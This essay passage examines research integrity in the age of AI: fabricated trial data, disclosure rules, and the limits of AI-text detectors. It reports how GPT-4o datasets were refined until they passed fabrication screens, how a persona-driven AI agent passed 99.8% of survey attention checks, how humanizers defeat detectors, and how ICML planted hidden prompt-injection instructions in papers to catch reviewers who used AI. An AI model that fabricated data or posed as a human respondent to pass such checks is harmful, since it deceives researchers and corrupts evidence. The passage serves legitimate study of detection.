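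A rule like this can also produce evidence that seems to support it. Suppose, with invented figures, that two countries each submit 100 trials, 20 of them false. If a journal examines every spreadsheet from one country and only ten from the other, it will find about 20 false trials from the first and two from the second. Its records will suggest that false trials are ten times as common in the first country, although the two rates are the same.

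Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, looked for a better warning sign in 209 of the trials from that year. Carlisle's analysis had classed 35 as problematic, and the journal had patient data for all 35. Little else reliably distinguished them from the rest. All 35 were single-centre trials, but so were 97% of the others. They tended to have fewer authors, though the two groups overlapped a lot. Bramley and colleagues add that the focus on certain countries may have let problematic trials from elsewhere go undetected.

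### Trial data from a language model

Language models can also fabricate the data for a whole trial. The blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* examines a fake eye-surgery dataset made with GPT-4 and lists seven flaws. For example, no values were missing, which almost never happens in a real clinic. The dataset also recorded planned operations at weekends.

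A fabricator can use the results of such checks to make a better fake. Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets for three fictional eye trials. They ran 304 statistical tests on the datasets, and 34% of the tests showed signs of fabrication. They then wrote more detailed instructions based on the flaws found in the first 12 datasets and generated 12 new ones. This time 4.6% of the tests showed signs of fabrication, and four of the 12 passed as authentic.

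This is search pressure, and it works better against data checks than against a proof kernel. Repeated attempts to pass a sound kernel can succeed only by producing a valid proof, but repeated attempts to pass a statistical screen can make invented patient data look more realistic. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one would probably need less help.

### Survey answers from AI agents

Researchers who run online surveys have treated a coherent set of answers as a sign that a person gave them. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, argues that this assumption no longer holds. Westwood built an AI agent that took on an invented identity and remembered its earlier answers. Posing as an 88-year-old woman, it reported that it had had three children but spent no time at their sports events because they had grown up. The agent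 passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, questions designed to catch people who aren't reading.

This shows that an agent can pass the usual checks, but not how many agents are taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that passing a check is much easier than staying on a well-run survey platform, which tracks each account's devices and behavior over time. Two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, one of those platforms.

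Estimates of how many AI agents answer online surveys vary. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study funded by Prolific that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were so poor that the researchers suspected they came from older scripted bots. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and hadn't let outsiders examine its detection tool.

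Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published the data behind *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tried their tests for AI agents on 211 people who took the survey in person, and 2.4% failed at least one of the five most effective tests. Across seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that recruits from Mechanical Turk. The Prolific rate was not clearly different from the in-person rate. Some of those who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted in text.

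Five tests worked, and attention checks weren't among them. The most effective test was based on how respondents typed their answers rather than what they wrote, so it was a check on where the answers came from.

One agent, whose designer knew the tests in advance, was never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, aren't reassured by this loss, because AI agents are rapidly getting cheaper. The agent would break even if its cost fell by about 84%. Someone who wanted to sway a poll might run it at a loss anyway.

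Tchernichovski and Jacoby also explain that even a perfectly coherent answer from an agent is flawed, because the agent can describe a shampoo fluently and at length but has never used it. The same problem arises when a real person has an AI do part of the task. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but verifying an account doesn't establish that the opinions submitted are its owner's.

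### Data that are openly synthetic

*Synthetic data* are artificial records that imitate real ones. Hospitals may use them to let outsiders test software without seeing patients' records. Synthetic data are legitimate if their makers label them as synthetic. The makers then claim only that the data resemble real data closely enough for some purpose, which others can check, and not that anyone measured them.

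*Synthesis and quality assessment of combined time-series and static medical data* describes two such checks. The researchers gave real and synthetic data to a model that predicts five-year survival from colon cancer, then compared the results. They also measured how close each synthetic record was to the nearest real one, because a near-copy could reveal a patient's private information.

How closely synthetic data match real data depends on the information used to generate them. In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, researchers asked GPT-4o for records of surgical patients. The records looked realistic even when the prompt contained no reference data, and they closely matched a real dataset when the prompt included that dataset's summary statistics.

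This also limits what we can learn from synthetic data. Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients, half of whom responded to a treatment, and generates 10,000 synthetic records from them. The margin of error for the response rate is about 7 percentage points with 200 patients. An analyst who treated the synthetic records as 10,000 real patients would report a margin of about 1 point, even though the hospital had no new patients. The synthetic records are useful for testing software, but a paper that presented them as trial data would be fraudulent.

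### Records of how the data were made

An auditor who doubted the blood pressure trial could ask for several things besides the table:

- the raw files, as they were before anyone corrected or averaged the readings;
- the monitor's own log, with the time of each reading;
- a *preregistration*, a public plan filed before the trial began;
- digitally signed records, which show who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since;
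- an independent *replication*, in which another team repeats the trial.

Most of these can be faked or can miss the problem. Someone can invent a raw file, and Ioannidis notes that the version researchers share may have gone through dozens of rounds of cleaning. A nurse can sign invented readings as easily as real ones. In Bramley and colleagues' sample, 94% of the problematic trials and 93% of the others had been preregistered, so preregistration didn't help tell them apart. A detailed plan can still limit how many analyses researchers try before reporting one, but only 5% of the trials had a registered analysis plan detailed enough to compare with the paper.

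Records are more convincing when someone other than the author holds them. A fabricator has to make the numbers in a spreadsheet agree with one another. If the hospital keeps the monitor's log and the pharmacy keeps its own list of who received the drug, the numbers have to agree with those too. Similarly, according to the blog post on the fake eye trial, an investigator would have found no entry in a trial registry, no written procedures and no backup data.

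Sometimes even the authors haven't seen the records. Carlisle recalls two papers on COVID-19 that relied on confidential patient data from a company called Surgisphere. The authors retracted both papers after learning that only one author had had access to the data.

Of the ways to check data, replication depends least on the original author's honesty. It is the closest equivalent to rerunning a proof checker, but it is slower and less conclusive. It produces new evidence about the drug but doesn't show whether the first team measured anyone, because a fabricator may have guessed the right answer and an honest team's result may fail to replicate by chance.

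### Everyone, or only suspected sources?

For data, treating everyone alike has to mean asking everyone where their data came from. A journal can ignore an author's country or use of AI, but it needs to know whether the patients in a dataset existed.

Carlisle used the country rule, but concludes that journals should assume any submission may be flawed and review patient data before publishing any randomized trial. Ioannidis also wants journals to require patient data for trials in general. People who combine trials in medical reviews can also apply one standard. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (2025) cites a project that put 374 trials from 18 reviews through the same trustworthiness screen. The project found that 95 trials should be excluded, and excluding them made an important difference to the conclusions of six reviews. Lisa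 Bero and colleagues, who work on such checks, acknowledge in Nature's *Medicine is plagued by untrustworthy clinical trials* (2023) that a common standard can still be unfair to individual authors.

For nine months from June 2023, *Anaesthesia* later requested patient data for every randomized trial it sent to referees. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that researchers supplied the data for 59 of 68 trials (87%). Six groups found errors in their own papers after the request, before anyone had checked the data, and one group withdrew its paper. This shows that a journal can ask everyone without losing most of its authors, but not how many of the 68 trials contained false data, because Bramley didn't check the results.

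Reading the data takes the most time. Ioannidis reports that Carlisle spent an average of three hours on each trial that had a spreadsheet. At that rate, the 59 spreadsheets would have taken someone with Carlisle's experience about 177 hours, or four and a half hours a week.

For surveys, the main burden of checking everyone falls on the respondents. Westwood said in Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) that the technology to verify human participation already exists. But Westwood also notes in the paper itself that identity checks raise privacy concerns, and that a person could pass one and then let an agent finish the survey. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect stronger checks, such as video or eye tracking, to deter undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid a registry.

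Losing those people can distort a survey more than the agents do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a wary minority makes up 20% of the population, and that 80% of them support a policy, compared with 40% of everyone else. True support is then 48%. If agents give 5% of the responses and all back the policy, the survey result will be about 51%. If an identity check removes every agent but also drives away half the minority, the result will be about 44%, which is further from the truth. A survey on a sensitive subject might do better with typing tests, which don't require anyone's name, and a platform with a low failure rate.

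Researchers who run a trial have fewer excuses for withholding data, because they already know who their patients are and can remove the names before sharing it. A journal that can't spend three hours on every trial could ask all authors for patient data, then examine a random sample of the spreadsheets and any that a quick screen flags. The analyst should not know the authors' names or country. After a few years, the random sample would show whether trials from some countries, or trials whose authors used AI, contained false data more often.

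## Can a rule work when authors report origin themselves?

A referee or maintainer usually learns that AI was involved in a proof or patch only if the author says so, because most have no outside record to check. A journal that doubts a trial, by contrast, can ask the hospital whether the patients existed. Spec Kit, a programming toolkit, requires contributors to disclose any AI help. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) quotes its reason that silence makes it harder "to determine how much scrutiny to apply". The rule therefore relies on contributors to disclose something that will bring their work extra scrutiny.

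### Why careless authors stay silent

When authors report their own use of AI, those whose work most needs checking have the most to gain from silence. A referee who learns that an author used AI may read more slowly, ask for more evidence and, as the experiments on disclosure suggest, trust the author less. An author who says nothing gets an ordinary review, and the referee will probably never find out. Disclosing loses a careful author some time, but a careless author may lose the publication, because a referee who reads more closely is likely to find the mistakes.

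Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers (the figures are invented). Of the 600 written without AI, 5% are wrong, as are 5% of the 200 written by careful AI users and 35% of the 200 written by careless AI users.

| Who discloses | Wrong among disclosed papers | Wrong among undisclosed papers |
|---|---|---|
| All AI users | 80 of 400 (20%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |
| Careful users and half the careless ones | 45 of 300 (15%) | 65 of 700 (9.3%) |
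| Careful users only | 10 of 200 (5%) | 100 of 800 (12.5%) |

Once all the careless users hide their AI use, the journal gives extra checks only to the careful users' papers, which are less likely to be wrong. If a second reading catches 80% of errors, the journal finds 64 of the 110 wrong papers by rereading the disclosed ones when everyone is honest, but only 8 when just the careful users disclose. In the time it takes to reread the careful users' papers, it could reread 200 papers chosen at random and find about 18 wrong ones.

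*The Disclosure Tax* (2026), from Washington University in St. Louis, describes a similar problem among mathematicians. Disclosure currently brings an author almost no benefit and an uncertain penalty, so everyone waits for someone else to go first. The essay predicts that the penalty would almost disappear if everyone disclosed. That may be true of the stigma, but if a journal uses disclosure to decide who gets a harsher review, that penalty remains however common disclosure becomes.

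*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) offers preregistration as a hopeful precedent. Researchers first resisted it as an admission that they couldn't be trusted, but it became a mark of quality within about a decade, largely because leading journals required and displayed it. Journals could try the same with statements about AI use, though it would be harder if they also used the statements to pick papers for tougher checks.

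Punishing concealment doesn't always help. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models an online platform that requires creators to label AI content. As AI becomes more valuable in the model, creators go from using it openly to a mixture of open and hidden use, and under some conditions penalties do more harm than good. But they do harm by making AI content less valuable, which would matter less to a journal trying to avoid errors.

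Fear of being judged can't fully explain why some authors don't disclose AI use. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) reports that in economics working papers, solo authors disclose it more often than teams do, even though readers then know who used the tool.

### How much authors disclose

In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) checked every new arXiv submission from one working week in September in classical analysis and representation theory for a statement about AI.

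| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

De Bie thinks the last figure probably understates the true share. If all 85 silent papers had used AI for the mathematics, the share would be 91%, so the count leaves a wide range of possible shares.

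De Bie also wrote to the authors about each of the 152 papers, asking for a statement or commenting on the one they had, and received 33 replies. Several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their papers. Others refused to name the model they had used. One said that AI had found a connection they had missed between their PhD thesis and another of their papers. Some of the replies were AI-generated. At least some authors, then, had left out a statement from habit and were willing to add one after a polite email, although those who replied may have been the most willing to disclose.

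De Bie wants authors who didn't use AI to say so too. Readers would then notice a missing statement, and an author who wanted to hide AI use would have to lie rather than say nothing, which fewer people may be willing to do. Springer has told the editors of one journal that it will require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of the year.

Earlier figures from across the sciences were far lower. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) found that only 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023 disclosed AI help with writing. They estimated that in early 2025, about 40 papers showed signs of AI for each one that disclosed it. AI-assisted writing grew just as fast at journals with AI policies as at those without. The estimates apply to groups of papers, and the method can mistake formulaic prose for AI writing.

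Disclosure can become common when a conference requires it. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rejects papers whose authors use language models extensively without disclosing it. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found AI statements in 64% of its 2026 submissions. But in 77% of those statements, the authors didn't say they took responsibility for the AI-assisted work. Across ICLR and a second conference, the most commonly disclosed uses were polishing text and editing code, which the surveyed researchers thought less important to disclose. Checking every submission with a statement more closely would hardly have narrowed the search for errors.

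*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (Li, Chase and colleagues, 2026) found that contributors disclosed AI use in 0.43% of pull requests to the median quantum computing project and 4.56% of those to the median mainstream scientific project. Yet 715 of the 917 people in its survey said they used AI for quantum tasks.

Some AI use goes unreported because projects forbid disclosing it. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined the instruction files that projects write for AI agents. Among projects with rules about commit messages (the notes attached to each change), about 7.5% forbid agents to credit AI and 3.5% require it. But among projects with rules about pull requests, 5.8% require disclosure and 1.9% forbid it.

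### Would detailed, compulsory statements help?

Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences urgently need to require detailed disclosure. Kretschmer served on the committee for SODA 2027, an algorithms conference that received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers in Kretschmer's pile, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. Half of those were obvious, but one of the others got good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages and hadn't noticed that the later proofs had no substance. One group admitted that they had never read their own submission, which they had generated in full to see whether it would get past human referees.

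SODA already required disclosure. According to Kretschmer, the rule was so vague it was almost useless, authors who broke it rarely faced discipline, and only a few honest authors gave enough detail to help. Kretschmer wants researchers to treat disclosure as a serious part of their work, but doesn't claim it will solve every problem.

More detail would make honest statements more useful, because a referee could see which lemma a model had proved. A precise rule would also make violations easier to prove. But people who submit a paper they have never read could also submit a detailed but false account of how they wrote it.

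In *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, Huiberts wants a methods section of about a page, because just crediting a model with the proof of Lemma 1 doesn't describe how anyone used the model. Huiberts wants this partly so that mathematicians learn about the tools as well as the theorems. Honest authors' accounts would still help with that even if other authors lied.

Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, argues against requiring authors to disclose AI use, while admitting to imposing such a rule on students. Authors who comply have to explain themselves, while dishonest ones can leave the box unchecked. Turner also expects reviewers to doubt anyone who claims to have used no AI, and cites the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology*, which doesn't require AI disclosures and holds authors responsible for whatever they publish. AI used to conduct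 the research still belongs in the methods section.

### Can detectors find what authors hide?

Detectors now do very well on text written entirely by humans or entirely by AI. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report that Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human ones. (One author works for Pangram's developer.) Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did about as well with a simple prompt, and wrongly flagged one human text.

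Even if a detector raises no false alarms in a sample that size, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, if arXiv used it to screen 40,000 human-written papers a month, it might wrongly accuse a dozen authors.

Detectors are much less useful for papers that AI has only edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested GPTZero and an older version of Pangram on the abstracts of published papers. Neither detector flagged any original abstract from 2013 to 2015. When a model rewrote abstracts to improve the prose, the detectors flagged 38% to 80% of them. But they flagged fewer than 4% of AI-written abstracts that had been run through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI prose. An honest author who wanted better English was therefore more likely to be flagged than someone who disguised a complete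 AI draft. Karr and colleagues tried only one humanizer, and newer detectors may be harder to fool.

The threshold for an accusation also affects how many honest writers are accused. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero's false alarms were very rare, but became about ten times as common when the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts.

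AI-written code is harder to detect. The best method tested in *From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) caught about 48% of files containing AI code when set to flag 1% of human files. If 300 of a project's 1,000 files contained AI code, the method would flag about 144 of them and 7 human files. A flag would then be good evidence of AI code, but about 156 of the roughly 849 unflagged files would contain AI code. The method did much worse when AI had only filled gaps in a human file.

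Style can mislead a detector of AI-generated code. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) gives an example in which a detector classified a human-written function as machine-generated because it was short and had no comments. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found a project that rejects pull requests on suspicion of undisclosed AI use. Under such a rule, a programmer who writes short, uncommented code could have their own work rejected.

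A trap can be more reliable than judging style. ICML, another machine-learning conference, let its 2026 reviewers choose between a policy that banned AI and one that allowed limited use. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organizers hid an instruction in each paper telling any AI model that read it to include two randomly chosen phrases in the review. They caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, and rejected 497 papers connected with them. They estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000, and a person checked every case. The trap mainly catches people who paste in a model's output, so more reviewers probably broke the ban.

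### Human plan, machine draft, human repair

Suppose a mathematician chooses a strategy, a model drafts the proof, the mathematician repairs a broken lemma and the model polishes the English. The label "AI-assisted" would be accurate, but it would also be accurate if the model had only polished the English. A referee would want to know which steps came from the model's draft and which the mathematician reworked.

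Turner argues that a detector can't establish whether someone asked a model for an argument and then wrote every sentence themselves. That may be changing, since Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 detected AI ideas in 98% of a small set of stories that people had written in their own words. But Gemini 4 Argon detected them in only 30%, and a borrowed plot may be easier to recognize than a borrowed proof strategy.

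Authors can also give a misleading account without meaning to. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) describes how someone who develops an argument with AI and then rewrites it may come to see the AI's part as scaffolding they have since replaced. Their use of AI may also seem minor to them when they compare themselves with someone who accepted everything the model wrote.

More detailed labels help a little. Hora and Robbes mention the picoclaw project, which asks whether a change is fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written. In mathematics, the CTAN package *mathAIdisclose* lets authors link a disclosure to a particular lemma or theorem, so a referee knows where to look. But a single lemma can go through several rounds of human and machine editing.

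### Checks that need less honesty

A journal could audit randomly chosen papers in depth, whatever their authors say about AI, which could also make authors more careful. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 hours of checking would cut a careless author's chance of an error from 35% to 5%. Suppose also that an audit catches 80% of errors, and that being caught is as bad for the author as losing 500 hours. Checking is then worth the author's time if the journal audits more than one paper in six. If audits don't change how authors behave, though, they miss most errors. In the example of 1,000 papers, auditing 200 leaves about 92 wrong papers undetected.

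Checks based on stakes or size also depend little on authors' honesty, because maintainers can see both for themselves. But authors may split their work into smaller pieces to avoid these checks. 闻乐 (2026) reports that arXiv already complains of "salami papers", which slice one piece of research into several submissions.

arXiv now limits the number of submissions instead. Gault (2026) reports that they have doubled in two years and that moderators are struggling to keep up. Since 1 October, every author in every field has been limited to two a month, and rejected papers count. According to 闻乐, arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September. It still received 42,000 new papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A cap can stop one person from flooding the system, but it does little if the growth comes from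 many people who each submit one or two papers. It also doesn't tell moderators which papers to read closely.

Reviewers could require evidence they can check themselves. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* asks authors to provide formal proofs where feasible, and Li and colleagues want software contributors to supply reproducible evidence for their changes. A kernel can check proof code even if the person submitting it lies about who wrote it. Software tests can leave more in doubt. Li and colleagues examined test circuits in three quantum programming frameworks and found that 98.9% used 20 qubits or fewer, and exact simulation becomes impractical beyond a few tens of qubits. A change could pass every test and still fail on the larger circuits that researchers care about. A project can also use logs from its own machines, which don't depend on the contributor's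 honesty.

Journals can also punish unchecked errors whatever their source. ICLR forbids false claims and fabricated data whether or not the author used AI. arXiv's one-year suspension applies only to unchecked AI output, but it relies on mistakes that moderators can see, so it works even if authors don't admit using AI.

Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) liked the suspension but doubted that arXiv could apply it widely. Anna Abalkina welcomed it as a measure against *paper mills*, businesses that sell papers to researchers. Reese Richardson cited an estimate that thousands of manuscripts with invented references will reach arXiv each year. Staff would have to judge every case and hear appeals. Richardson argued that if they pursued only a few cases, other authors would have little reason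 to check their references.

The number of cases arXiv must pursue depends on how much authors would lose if suspended. If checking the references takes two hours and a suspension is as bad for the author as losing 500 hours, a 1 in 250 chance of being suspended is enough to make checking worthwhile. A researcher who posts regularly might well check at those odds. A paper mill has less to lose, because arXiv would suspend the customer whose name is on the paper, and the mill could sell the next paper to somebody else.
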